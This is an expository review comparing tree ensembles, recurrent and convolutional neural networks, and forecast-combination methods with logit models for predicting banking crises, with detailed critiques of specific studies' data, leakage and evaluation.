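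A random forest makes its trees differ in two ways. Each tree trains on its own random draw from the observations, and at each split the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen indicators. Extremely randomised trees (or extreme trees) go further by randomising the cut-offs. Each tree trains on all the data, but at each split the algorithm draws one random cut-off for each candidate indicator and keeps the best of those. A forest might split at credit growth of 4.3 percent because that figure separates two particular crises from their neighbours. An extreme tree can't tune its cut-offs so finely. Each tree is therefore cruder, but the trees have less in common and their average is smoother.

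Beutel and colleagues suspected that the trees in their forest remained highly correlated (a high ρ) because they were trained on the same few booms. Extreme trees address that problem most directly, but the study did not test them.

### The comparison on 17 countries

Bluwstein and colleagues used ten domestic indicators and two global ones, which were the average credit growth and average yield curve slope of all other countries. After exclusions, they had 1,249 country-years, of which 95 fell one or two years before a crisis.

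They scored the models mainly by cross-validation, dividing the observations at random into five parts and repeating the division at least 100 times. They kept the two pre-crisis years of each crisis in the same part, so that a model could not learn from one and be tested on the other. They chose each method's settings by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data. The first column of results below comes from this exercise, and the other three come from a separate forecasting test. All figures are AUCs.

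| Method | Cross-validation, 1870–2016 | Forecasts, 1946–2016 | Forecasts, 1946–2003 | Forecasts, 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme trees | 0.870 | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.870 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.846 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.700 | 0.911 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.872 |
| Logit | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| Single decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.867 |

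In cross-validation, extreme trees beat the logit by 0.048, while the neural network beat it by only 0.007. The gain is therefore largely specific to averaged trees rather than shared by flexible models in general. Penalised logits, which shrink the coefficients to limit overfitting, did no better than the plain logit.

At a hit rate of 80 percent, the logit has a false alarm rate of 31 percent and extreme trees have a rate of 18 percent. Among the 1,154 calm observations, that is roughly 360 false alarms for the logit and 210 for the trees, with 76 correct warnings from each. About one in six of the logit's warnings is correct, compared with about one in four of the trees'. At a hit rate of 70 percent, the false alarm rates are 16 percent for the logit and 10 percent for the trees. The value of this reduction depends on how much harm a needless restriction does.

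Extreme trees completely missed six of the 49 crises. Some of these began with exposures that domestic totals do not show, such as British banks' losses in Argentina in 1890. Japan's 1997 crisis counts as a miss even though the model gave warnings in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Other chronologies date that crisis to 1992, which would make some of those warnings correct rather than false alarms.

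The lead over the logit remained between 0.03 and 0.07 when Bluwstein and colleagues changed how they removed trends, measured growth over one to five years, added house prices or widened the pre-crisis window to four years. It disappeared when they kept only the 901 observations with separate figures for household and business loans, 52 of them pre-crisis. Extreme trees, the random forest and the logit then all scored 0.83 on the original indicators. This is what one would expect if trees need more crises to learn from than a logit does, although the smaller sample may differ in other ways.

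Cross-validation also overstates the performance of all these models to some degree, because a model can train on data from Denmark in 2006 and then be tested on Sweden in the same year. When Bluwstein and colleagues kept all the observations from a given year together, extreme trees had an AUC of 0.765. They report stable results across the four versions of cross-validation they tried.

### The harder test

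In the forecasting test, Bluwstein and colleagues predicted each year from 1946 to 2016 with models trained only on data up to two years earlier. The ranking changed, with the neural network now first. The random forest finished 0.003 ahead of the logit, and the lead of extreme trees over the logit halved to 0.024. None of the differences was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, in the full period or either part of it.

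Bluwstein and colleagues conclude that machine learning outperforms the logit in forecasting as well as in cross-validation. Its scores are higher, but the test includes too few crises to show whether the methods are better than the logit or merely equal to it. A real gain of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily go undetected. The scores are also slightly inflated because the researchers balanced the classes by either duplicating crisis observations or discarding calm ones, then reported whichever gave the better result for each method.

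The trees outperformed the logit mostly in the years before 2004. From 2004 on, extreme trees scored 0.870 and the logit 0.867, so they performed almost equally on the 2007–08 crisis, which dominates every modern test.

The same column has the best counterevidence to the Bundesbank result. Beutel and colleagues' forest scored 0.521 on the years after mid-2005, while Bluwstein and colleagues' random forest scored 0.846 on nearly the same years, so a forest need not perform poorly on new data. Bluwstein and colleagues used annual data, crises going back to the nineteenth century and global indicators, any of which could account for the difference. Their code and data are public, so other researchers can investigate (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, *Replication Material for "Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction"*, 2023).

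### A forest that picks the indicators for a tree

Alessi and Detken, both at the European Central Bank, used a random forest on quarterly data from 1970, covering 21 EU countries and 25 crises. They counted a warning as correct if it came one to five years before a crisis. Many of their more than 30 indicators had gaps, which trees can work around. A logit in its usual form drops any row with a gap, so to keep data from 1970 they had to remove seven countries and most of the indicators from their logit.

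Alessi and Detken's forest of 100,000 trees had an AUC of 0.94. A logit on the longer sample scored 0.84, and another on seven similar countries since 1980 scored 0.93. Alessi and Detken point out that the second logit had an easier task. Because the samples differ, neither comparison is strong evidence about which method predicts better. The forest's 6 percent error rate also calls for caution, because each tree was tested on quarters left out of its training but had usually been trained on neighbouring quarters of the same boom.

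They called the forest a black box whose predictions would be hard to defend, and did not propose basing policy directly on it. They used it to rank the indicators, then grew a single readable tree from the best ones. In that tree, a country is in the most common danger group if its debt service ratio is above 18 percent, bank credit is above 92 percent of GDP and household credit is above 54.5 percent of GDP. Of the 139 quarters that met all three conditions, 90 percent were pre-crisis. An official can easily check such a rule. But a tree this specific is unstable, as described above, and the 90 percent figure only shows how well the rule fits past data.

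In a stricter test, a tree grown only on information available in mid-2006 gave warnings for eight countries. Crises followed in six of them (France, Ireland, Spain, Sweden, Denmark and the UK) but not in Finland or Italy. The tree missed crises in Greece, Portugal, the Netherlands, Latvia and Slovenia, though the last two had too little data to follow it to its end. Its hit rate was therefore 55 percent (6 of 11) and its false alarm rate 20 percent (2 of 10). This is useful, but much worse than the 85 percent and 4 percent that the full-sample tree achieved on the data used to build it.

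The choice of crisis list also affects how well the tree appears to perform. Alessi and Detken's list drops 15 crises that had no link to a domestic credit boom and adds four near-misses that did, which suits a model built on credit indicators. It also treats Germany as calm after 2006, so the tree's lack of a warning there counts as correct, but Greenwood and colleagues' list has a German crisis in 2008.

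### AdaBoost on 100 countries

Pooling more countries is one way to get more crises to train a model on. Casabianca, Catalano and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning approach to rank the determinants of banking crises*, assembled 142 crises from 1970 to 2017, 55 in 33 advanced economies and 87 in 67 emerging ones. They compared a logit with AdaBoost, which builds trees one after another, giving more weight each time to the observations that the previous trees got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote of the trees. This method can pick up unusual kinds of crisis, but it can also overfit to mislabelled observations. To limit this, they used only 30 small trees.

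The models were trained on data up to 2005, then refitted as they predicted each year from 2006 to 2017. The results are medians over 100 resampled runs.

| | Logit AUC | AdaBoost AUC | Logit usefulness | AdaBoost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.481 | 0.874 | −0.744 | 0.510 |
| Emerging economies | 0.636 | 0.822 | −0.190 | 0.212 |

This is the widest gap in favour of trees in any of these studies. One reason to distrust its size is that the logit did worse than chance in advanced economies, while Beutel and colleagues' logit scored 0.852 on much the same wave of crises. One likely cause of the poor result is the filter that Casabianca and colleagues used to remove trends from credit and debt. They set it for ordinary business cycles, so it treats much of a decade-long credit boom as trend. Alessi and Detken's slowest filter assumes that financial cycles last four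 times as long as business cycles.

The second reason is that the models were trained on labels no forecaster could have had at the time. To predict 2007, Casabianca and colleagues used data through 2006, with 2005 and 2006 already labelled as pre-crisis years for countries that had a crisis in 2007 or 2008. They write that AdaBoost caught many cases in 2006 and 2007 because it could use the information on 2005. The logit had the same labels, but a flexible method is better at exploiting the similarity between one year and the next. Beutel and colleagues and Bluwstein and colleagues both left a gap between training and test data that largely prevents this leakage.

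AdaBoost also beat the logit when Casabianca and colleagues limited the sample to the 15 countries in the Bundesbank study, and a random forest generally performed between the two. The emerging-economy result is weak evidence because its test period has only ten pre-crisis observations.

### More recent head-to-head tests

Newer studies have covered more methods and events without settling the argument. du Plessis and Fritsche (2022), in *New Forecasting Methods for an Old Problem*, tested 13 algorithms on 17 countries and 90 crises since 1870, predicting forward in time. Random forests and gradient boosting (another method that adds trees one at a time) performed best, with 77 percent of forecasts correct. This percentage is hard to interpret for rare events, since a rule that never warned would be right in about 96 percent of all those country-years. Some of their tests also used indicators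 from the crisis year itself, so they measured whether a model could recognise a crisis rather than warn of one.

The same problem appears in *Forecasting Financial Crises with Public Macro-Demographic Indicators* (Bei and Zhu, 2026), where one model was right 91 percent of the time on new data but almost never predicted the event. The paper compares penalised logits with two kinds of gradient-boosted trees and a deep network on monthly US data. The logits were the most accurate and stable at all three horizons, with an AUC of up to 0.91 at six months and 0.99 at eighteen. The trees were competitive only at the longer horizons. Despite the paper's title, the event predicted is a US recession. The US has had few recessions, so an AUC of 0.99 doesn't show how well the models would predict banking crises.

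*Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System For Banking Crises*, a 2026 preprint on Nigeria, compares a logit, random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on annual data from 1954 to 2014. The test years rightly come after the training years, but they contain too few crisis observations to measure a hit rate.

Schmitt (2026), in *Algorithmic Monitoring*, made the most careful of the 2026 comparisons. He predicted whether the next month would be one of high stress in the US stock market, using measures such as how widely individual share returns differ and how many shares fall by 5 percent or more in a day. He refitted every model on an expanding window of past data and corrected the trees' probabilities so that, for example, a forecast of 20 percent would come true about a fifth of the time. Random forests and boosted trees did not consistently beat a penalised logit at ranking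 the months or giving accurate probabilities, even though stress of this kind is more common than banking crises and so gave the trees more events to learn from. Schmitt attributes this to noisy financial data, unstable relationships and effective samples that remain small even when the data are monthly.

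## The case for deep networks that read indicators as sequences

A tree ensemble, like a logit, makes each prediction from a single row of numbers. The researcher has to put any information about the past into that row beforehand, for example as a gap from trend or as growth over three years. Advocates of deep networks think this throws information away. Because the weaknesses behind a banking crisis build up over years, these advocates want a model that reads the whole series and learns from the data which parts matter.

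Lags (indicator values from earlier years) seem to help even ordinary methods. In the study by du Plessis and Fritsche, six of the 13 algorithms, none of them a neural network, performed best when the indicators included lags. But a logit can use lags too, so the case for a network depends on it doing something a lagged logit cannot.

### What a logit with lags cannot express

A logit given five years of credit growth treats them as five separate indicators:

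z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄ + β₅x₅

Here x₁ is growth this year and x₅ is growth four years ago. The logit can account for order by giving recent years more weight than old ones, but it is limited because each year adds its own amount to z, whatever happened in the other years.

Suppose credit grows by 6 percent a year for five years in one country, while in another it grows by 26 percent in one year and 1 percent in each of the other four. The totals are the same, but a researcher might think the sustained boom more dangerous, since a single jump can come from a temporary collapse in GDP. The jump could fall in any of the five years, and no lagged logit can rank the sustained boom above all five possibilities, because the average of its five coefficients would have to be larger than every one of them.

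A plain neural network, also called a multilayer perceptron, can do it. Between the indicators and the final sum it inserts a layer of hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the indicators and bends it:

hⱼ = tanh(wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼ₅x₅ + bⱼ)

The tanh function flattens out at −1 and 1, so very large values count for little more than large ones. The network then feeds the h values, instead of the raw indicators, into a logit. If five hidden units each take one year's growth divided by 5, the sustained boom scores 5 × tanh(1.2) = 4.2 and the single jump scores 1.8. Without tanh, the hidden layer would only compute weighted sums, and the network would reduce to a logit.

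An analyst who suspected this pattern could also capture it by capping each year's growth by hand and then running an ordinary logit. The network's advantage is that it can learn the pattern without anyone suspecting it. That advantage made little difference in the cross-validation by Bluwstein and colleagues, where the plain network barely beat the logit.

A plain network treats credit growth last year and credit growth three years ago as unrelated inputs, so it cannot apply a pattern learned at one position in the window to the same pattern a year earlier or later. This makes poor use of data that contain only a few dozen crises. Recurrent and convolutional networks are built to avoid this problem.

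### The LSTM and the GRU

A recurrent network goes through the years in order. At each step it combines the new indicators with a running summary of everything before them:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

The network uses the same weights W, U and b for every year, so what it learns about a credit surge applies wherever in the window the surge occurs. Finadium's *Recurrent neural networks “greatly” improve predicting systemic financial crises*, a short summary of a Bank of Finland study, describes this sharing as a way to limit overfitting by keeping the number of parameters down.

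The basic design has trouble with long sequences because an early year's influence on the final summary shrinks at each later step. If each step halves it, the first of five years keeps about 6 percent of its influence, and the first of 24 months keeps about a ten-millionth. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to that influence, so the network learns almost nothing from the distant past, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

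Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to solve the difficulty networks have in learning from inputs many steps back. Besides its output, an LSTM carries a quantity called the cell, c, from year to year and controls it with three gates. Each gate works like a small logit, written s( ) below, that takes this year's indicators and last year's output and produces a number between 0 and 1.

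| Part | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = s(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁) | Share of the old cell value to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = s(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂) | Share of the new information to add |
| New information | nₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃) | Candidate value computed from this year |
| Cell | cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜnₜ | Updated memory |
| Output gate | oₜ = s(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄) | Share of the memory to pass on |
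| Output | hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ) | Summary used for the prediction |

After the last year, a final logit turns h into a crisis probability.

Suppose a cell tracks credit, and strong lending adds 0.6 to it each year, with the input gate fully open and the forget gate keeping 90 percent of the old value. Over five years, the cell accumulates from 0.60 to 1.14, 1.63, 2.06 and 2.46. Now suppose a second country has the same lending, but a share price crash in the fourth year lowers the forget gate to 0.1 for that year. Its cell falls to 0.76 that year and ends at 1.29, because the crash led the network to discount the first three years of lending. A lagged logit could lower its total for the crash, but it would still give those three years of lending the same weight in both countries.

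The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which dates from 2014, does much the same with two gates and no separate cell. A reset gate r decides how much of the old summary to use when computing the new information, and an update gate u decides how far to replace the old summary with it:

nₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + U(rₜhₜ₋₁) + b)

hₜ = (1 − uₜ)hₜ₋₁ + uₜnₜ

The GRU has fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size, which should suit small datasets. Both designs help most when sequences are long, but crisis data often contain only a few annual values per prediction. Over five years, even a basic recurrent network loses only part of the early signal.

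### Dilated convolutions

A temporal convolutional network, or TCN, drops the running summary. It slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along the series, and at each date the filter takes a weighted sum of the current value and a few earlier ones:

yₜ = w₁xₜ₋₍ₖ₋₁₎d + … + wₖ₋₁xₜ₋d + wₖxₜ

K is the number of values the filter covers and d, the dilation, is the spacing between them. The filter uses no value later than t, which makes the convolution "causal". As in a recurrent network, the same weights apply at every date.

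Suppose credit growth over four years is 2, 3, 5 and 8 percent. A filter of size 2 with weights −1 and 1 and a dilation of 1 computes the yearly changes in that growth, which are 1, 2 and 3. A second layer with a dilation of 2 and weights of one half averages the latest change with the one from two years before, and gives 2. This result measures how much lending has accelerated, using all four years of data. Doubling the dilation at each layer extends the reach quickly, so four layers with a filter size of 2 and dilations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover 16 years. Between layers the network applies a nonlinear function to the values, as a plain network does. It usually also adds each block's input back to its output, which makes deep stacks easier to train.

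A TCN trains faster than an LSTM on long series because it processes all dates at once instead of one after another. The extra speed matters for speech or text, but hardly for a table of a thousand country-years.

### Recurrent networks on 17 countries

The main evidence for recurrent networks is a Bank of Finland study, *Predicting systemic financial crises with recurrent neural networks* (Tölö 2020), which used the Jordà-Schularick-Taylor database of 17 countries from 1870 to 2016 to predict crises one to five years ahead. Earlier researchers had found that simple neural networks outperformed the logit. Tölö found that LSTMs and GRUs improved significantly on them, and the result held in extensive sensitivity analysis. He attributes the gain to more robust predictions from time series data.

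The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Economic Crisis Prediction and Early Warning* (2026) reports that, at a hit rate of 80 percent, Tölö's LSTM had a false alarm rate of about 20 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the logit model. A central bank using the LSTM would have received about half as many false alarms while catching the same number of crises.

Tölö's LSTM cut false alarms relative to its logit benchmark by more than the extreme trees of Bluwstein and colleagues did, but the two methods ended at about the same rate, 20 percent for the LSTM and 18 percent for the trees. The LSTM was compared with a weaker logit than the trees were, whose benchmark had a false alarm rate of 31 percent. The studies differ in their indicators, horizons and tests, so Tölö's task may have been harder, or his logit may have been worse. The trees reached 18 percent using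 single rows of data with growth rates already calculated, so these results cannot show that reading the sequence produced the LSTM's gain.

Bei and Zhu raise a different objection, citing Tölö as an example of gains that appear in cross-validation but can disappear in a true out-of-sample test. The neural network of Bluwstein and colleagues partly addresses this, since it compared better with the other methods in forecasting than in cross-validation. But it was a plain network, and its lead was not statistically significant.

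### Training on neighbouring countries

Every study so far has pooled countries to obtain enough crises, but some advocates of neural networks are sceptical of this practice. Ristolainen (2018), in *Predicting Banking Crises with Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that early warning models generalise badly partly because they apply one linear rule to countries that differ. By combining a neural network with regional datasets, he could predict all the banking crises in his test set at a 24-month horizon from information on earlier crises. For some countries, training on regional data significantly improved the predictions.

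*Were Scandinavian Banking Crises Predictable?* (2015) had tried the idea on a smaller scale, with monthly Scandinavian data, and found the Finnish and Swedish crises of 1991 "quite predictable".

A model that always warns would catch every crisis in a test set, so a model's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it raises. If regional data help because Nordic crises resemble one another, a logit fitted to the region might improve too, and the gain would be due as much to the choice of countries as to the network. A regional dataset also contains fewer crises than a pooled one, although a flexible model needs more, and using monthly data adds observations but no crises.

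### A convolutional network tested on 1990–2016

Chen, Huang and Ge (*An Early Warning System for Financial Crises*, 2024) compared a TCN with an LSTM, a GRU, a plain network and a logit, again on the Jordà-Schularick-Taylor database. The five indicators were the growth of loans relative to GDP, real share prices, real house prices and real GDP, plus the current account balance. Each model received up to five lags of each indicator and predicted whether a crisis would begin the following year. They removed post-crisis years, as other researchers do.

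They fitted the models on data from 1870–1974, used 1975–1989 to choose settings such as the number of units, then refitted on everything up to 1989 and tested on 1990–2016. The training data contained 37 crises among 1,150 observations, and the test data contained 17 among 328.

| Model | AUC | False alarm rate at a hit rate of 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| TCN | 0.762 | Under 30 percent |
| GRU | 0.673 | About 60 percent |
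| LSTM | 0.652 | About 60 percent |
| Plain network | 0.639 | About 65 percent |
| Logit | 0.500 | Nearly 80 percent |

The models are trained only on data up to 1989 and tested on later years, including the 2008 crisis, so there is little room for later data to leak into earlier predictions. However, Chen and colleagues used early stopping, which halts training when the score on held-out data stops improving. Once they had merged the validation years into the training data, no separate held-out years were left before 1990, and they do not report which data they used to decide when to stop. If they used the test years, the networks' scores are too high.

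Even if the reported results are taken at face value, most of the TCN's warnings would be false. An 80 percent hit rate means it would catch about 14 of the 17 crises, and a 30 percent false alarm rate means it would also flag about 93 of the 311 calm observations, so roughly one warning in eight would be correct. The warnings would also come late, because the model predicts crises no more than a year ahead, a period that Beutel and colleagues leave out of their prediction window.

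The claim that the TCN beats the econometric standard depends on the logit's score of 0.500, which is what guessing would produce. Other researchers' logits do far better on this database. In the forecasting test of Bluwstein and colleagues, the logit scored 0.789 over 1946–2016 and 0.867 over 2004–2016, both above the TCN's 0.762. The tests are not equivalent, because their logit had more indicators, a longer window and annual refitting, but those differences are unlikely to explain a score of 0.500.

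Chen and colleagues list a range of logit settings to search, yet report the result for the "default" settings, while every network got tuned ones. The logit's score of exactly 0.5 is also suspicious. A model can get that score if it gives every observation the same probability, or if someone computes the AUC from yes-or-no predictions and the model never predicts a crisis, which is common with rare events and an unadjusted threshold. Either would be a fault in how the researchers ran or scored the logit. They describe the TCN as an improvement of about 50 percent in "precision" over the logit, but that figure is the ratio of 0.762 to 0.500, which means little when the lower score is no better than chance.

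The comparison among the networks is more informative because all of them got similar treatment. The TCN leads by 0.09 to 0.12, though with 17 test crises a gap of that size could be partly luck. A longer memory does not explain this lead, although Chen and colleagues credit the TCN's larger receptive field, meaning the stretch of the past that can affect a prediction. The inputs go back only five lags, and the LSTM and the GRU received the same years. The filter selected for the TCN covers eight values, so a single layer already spans the whole window and dilation adds nothing.

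### Growth alone does almost as well

Chen and colleagues also retrained the TCN on every subset of the five indicators, 31 models in all, with the same settings. These results are the best available check on whether the network found a stable pattern.

| Indicators given to the TCN | AUC |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.762 |
| GDP growth only | 0.747 |
| All except the current account | 0.696 |
| All except house prices | 0.646 |
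| All except GDP growth | 0.591 |
| All except loans | 0.480 |
| All except share prices | 0.244 |

GDP growth alone gives an AUC of 0.747, so the other four indicators together add 0.015. None of the other 29 subsets beats growth alone. Adding share prices to growth, for instance, lowers the AUC to 0.711.

The AUC of 0.244 in the last row of the table is stranger. It means that in about three-quarters of comparisons between a calm year and a pre-crisis year, the model gave the calm year the higher crisis probability. A model with useless inputs should score near 0.5, so this one must have learned a relationship that ran the other way after 1990, or training must have gone wrong. A TCN with loans, house prices and GDP growth scores 0.673, but adding the current account lowers the score to 0.244, and adding share prices as well raises it to 0.762. Small changes in the inputs should not move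 a sound model from good to worse than chance and back.

Averaging the results by number of indicators shows the same pattern. The mean AUC is 0.61 for models with one indicator, 0.62 for two, 0.62 for three and 0.53 for four, but 0.76 for the single model with all five. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues chose the settings for the five-indicator model, and the smaller models may have needed different ones. Or the five-indicator result may have been a lucky run. The selected learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.1, the highest value they tried and a hundred times the LSTM's. Large steps tend to make the outcome depend on the random starting point. Training each model from many starting points and reporting the spread would show whether luck explains the result, but they give only one AUC per model.

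The patterns the network learned also fit awkwardly with the argument for sequence models, which starts from the slow build-up of credit and asset prices. On their own, loan growth scores 0.581 and house prices score 0.534. Chen and colleagues explain the importance of GDP growth by noting that output contracts sharply in financial crises, but the model has to warn in the year before a crisis. Their Shapley values, which divide the AUC among the indicators, come from the same 31 unstable scores and do not show whether fast or slow growth raised the predicted risk.

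The house price data may be part of the problem. In the summary statistics, real house prices rise by an average of 7.2 percent a year, which would mean doubling every ten to twelve years for well over a century. The median, 5.41 percent, is the same as for share prices. Either the table or the series contains an error, and an error in the series could explain why house prices, one of the strongest indicators in other studies, contribute nothing here.

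### A recurrent network that overfits

The clearest negative result for a sequence model comes from Bei and Zhu, who predicted US recessions, not banking crises. They used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window of months forwards and backwards, with an attention layer that assigns each month a weight in the final prediction. The table compares its AUCs with those of whichever penalised logit did best on the final holdout period.

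| Months ahead | LSTM: training | LSTM: validation | LSTM: holdout | Logit: training | Logit: validation | Logit: holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 18 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

The LSTM fits the training data well at every horizon but fails on new data. At 12 months, it ranks the holdout months worse than chance. Bei and Zhu conclude that it overfits. They also found that small changes in the training data sometimes shifted its predictions substantially.

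The holdout results are weaker evidence for the logit than they appear. Bei and Zhu fitted three penalised logits, and a different one came first at each horizon, so picking the best one after seeing the results overstates how well the method performs. At 18 months, the winning logit had a validation AUC of 0.68 against the LSTM's 0.87, so a researcher choosing between them on the validation results alone would have chosen the LSTM. That logit then scored 0.99 on the holdout, probably because the holdout period was easy to predict. Similarly, the logit of Beutel and colleagues did better on the years after 2005 than on its own training data.

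The attention weights are evidence about whether the sequence helped. At six months ahead, the network put about half its weight on each of the two most recent months and almost none on the other 22. At 12 and 18 months, every month in the window received between 0.041 and 0.043, and an equal split would be 0.042. The weights were also nearly the same before recessions as at other times. The nearly equal weights show that the attention layer did not favor any part of the two years, but order may still have mattered, because an LSTM passes information from month to month before attention is applied.

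Bei and Zhu had also extracted much of the information in the sequences by hand. Before fitting any model, they computed rolling averages, trends, volatility and falls from previous peaks for each indicator, and gave these to all the models. The logit's single row of inputs therefore included a summary of the past. They suggest that time patterns were either weak in these data or impossible to learn from so few recessions, but their experiment does not show which.

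One detail of the training works against the purpose of an early warning. Bei and Zhu wanted to reward earlier signals, so they gave each pre-recession month a weight:

weight = 1 + α(H − Δ)/H

H is the horizon and Δ is the number of months until the recession starts. With H = 18 and α = 1, a month 17 months before the recession gets a weight of 1.06 and the month just before it gets 1.94, so late warnings count more. This probably does not explain why the LSTM performed worse, because the same weights apply to all the models, but it makes the study weak evidence about which method warns earliest.

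### Other recent comparisons

*Inside the black box* (2023) also studies US recessions but reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares LSTMs and GRUs with linear models on data from 1967 to 2021, a period with eight recessions, and finds the recurrent networks worth using, especially for longer-term forecasts. The two studies can disagree this much because each ranking depends on very few recessions and on how the researchers prepared the indicators.

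Researchers have also applied these designs to other kinds of crisis. *Early warning system for currency crises using long short-term memory* (Barthélémy, Gautier and Rondeau, 2024), for example, uses LSTMs and GRUs. For stock market crises, the 2026 review of 47 studies describes deep networks as more accurate than the alternatives, but also as more sensitive to their settings than trees and needing more data.

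Ordinary macroeconomic forecasting, which has far more data, offers little evidence that the logit needs more flexibility. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, forecast the full range of possible outcomes for variables such as unemployment from a large set of indicators. Shrinkage, which holds a model's weights close to zero unless the data clearly support larger ones, was essential, and nonlinearities improved accuracy only slightly. Crises may be more nonlinear than ordinary fluctuations, so this finding applies to them only in part.

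Some researchers already use sequence models to check simpler ones. In *ABL & Systemic Risk*, a presentation on asset-based lending at a Bank of Finland and ESRB conference, Ding and Goulding (2026) made a small logit their headline model and used a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a large network that combines recurrent layers with attention, only as a cross-check. They had 67 quarters of data, seven of them quarters of stress, and described their architecture choices as "dictated by sample size, not maximalism".

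Adding a new source of data can improve predictions more than changing the architecture. Ristolainen, Roukka and Nyberg (2024), in *A thousand words tell more than just numbers*, collected 171,711 economic headlines from six newspapers, covering the same 17 countries from 1870 to 2016. They sorted the headlines into 110 topics with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and used each topic's yearly share of headlines as an indicator. Adding these to the usual macroeconomic and financial indicators raised the AUC by 11 to 13 points at horizons of two to four years, to between 0.91 and 0.96, and the headline indicators alone did about as well.

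Those scores are probably somewhat inflated. Ristolainen and colleagues tested on observations left out of each training draw, so the training data could include neighbouring years of the same boom. They also fitted the topics to headlines from the whole period, so the topic definitions for 1907 depend on newspapers from 2008. They report that the headlines improved predictions both before and after the Second World War, and also in a separate forecasting test.

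## The case for combining many models

In the studies described so far, the best model depended on the countries, the indicators and the test years. Bluwstein and colleagues' neural network, for example, came fourth in cross-validation and first in forecasting. Some economists conclude that relying on any single model is a mistake. If housing and credit give the best warning of one crisis, and interest rates or capital flows the best warning of the next, a forecaster who uses only one model will eventually be using the wrong one. These economists would instead run many models and weight each one according to its past errors.

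Economists have averaged forecasts since at least 1969, and Holopainen and Sarlin found that combinations of models did best in their comparison of early warning methods for Europe. Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2020) extended this approach in *Answering the Queen* with online aggregation, a machine learning method that can change each model's weight every quarter.

### How the weights change

Each quarter, every model gives a probability that the country is in a pre-crisis window, and the forecaster takes a weighted average of these probabilities. Once the outcome is known, each model receives a loss, here the squared error that the Brier score averages. The weights for the next forecast then follow from the accumulated losses:

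wⱼ ∝ exp(−η × Lⱼ)

Lⱼ is the total loss of model j so far, and η is the learning rate, which sets how strongly past losses affect the weights. The forecaster rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose η is 2 and two models have total losses of 0.2 and 0.7. Then exp(−0.4) is 0.67 and exp(−1.4) is 0.25, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first model now gives a probability of 0.3 and the second gives 0.8, the combined forecast is 0.43. If the quarter is pre-crisis, their total losses rise by 0.49 and 0.04, and the second model's one correct alarm makes the weights almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.48.

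Fouliard and colleagues used a variant that scores each model by whether giving it more weight would have improved the combined forecast. In the example, the combined forecast of 0.43 was too low, so the variant favors the model with the higher probability more strongly and raises its weight to 0.53. The method can therefore search for good combinations as well as good single models.

They tried four aggregation rules:

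- The exponentially weighted average is the rule just described.
- Fixed share adds a step that hands a small part of the total weight back to all the models each quarter. Without it, a model whose total loss is 5 higher than the leader's has about 1/22,000 of the leader's weight at η = 2, and would need a long run of successes to matter again.
- Online gradient descent moves the weights a small step each quarter in the direction that would have reduced the last known error.
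- Ridge aggregation refits the weights to all past outcomes, with a penalty on large weights, and allows weights below 0 or above 1.

### What the guarantee covers

The method's main attraction is a mathematical guarantee that needs no theory of how crises arise. Its subject is regret, the combined forecast's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed combination of the models, which nobody can identify until afterwards. For the exponentially weighted average, with suitably scaled losses, N models and T periods:

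regret ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/2

The regret bound depends on the number of models, N, only through ln(N), so adding models raises it slowly. Going from 26 models to 260 raises ln(N) from 3.3 to 5.6. With a well-chosen η, the regret per period shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

The guarantee is relative, so the models in the set may all be poor. If they all miss a crisis, the combination will miss it too. Fouliard and colleagues make the same point ("garbage in", "garbage out") and add that their method could not foresee a kind of crisis that has never happened, such as one caused by a cyberattack.

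The bound is also weak over short periods. In the French test, with 26 models and 73 quarters, no choice of η brings it below about 22, or 0.30 per quarter. A forecaster with no skill who announced a 50 percent probability every quarter would lose 0.25 each time and so meet the bound. Learning can be faster when one model is clearly better than the others. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, builds on results in which the bound depends on the gap between the best model and the others. But the simplest of those results assumes that each period is an independent draw from an unchanging process, which is not true of the quarters of a credit boom.

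A fixed combination also fits poorly with the argument for combining models, because it is the wrong benchmark if the best model changes over time. Fixed share has a guarantee, with a looser bound, relative to sequences in which the best model switches, but it did worse than the simpler rule in the French test.

### Twenty-six models in four countries

Fouliard and colleagues used quarterly data from 1985 to 2019 for seven countries and the European list of crisis dates, which they extended to the United States. Four of their 26 models came from earlier research and central bank practice: a dynamic probit (a close relative of the logit), two logits on pooled country data, and an average of several regressions. Three were more flexible: a random forest, a support vector machine and a generalised additive model (a regression that lets each indicator have a curved effect). The other 19 were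 penalised logits, most of them built around a theme such as credit, housing or foreign exposure. None of the models was a neural network, although the method could include them.

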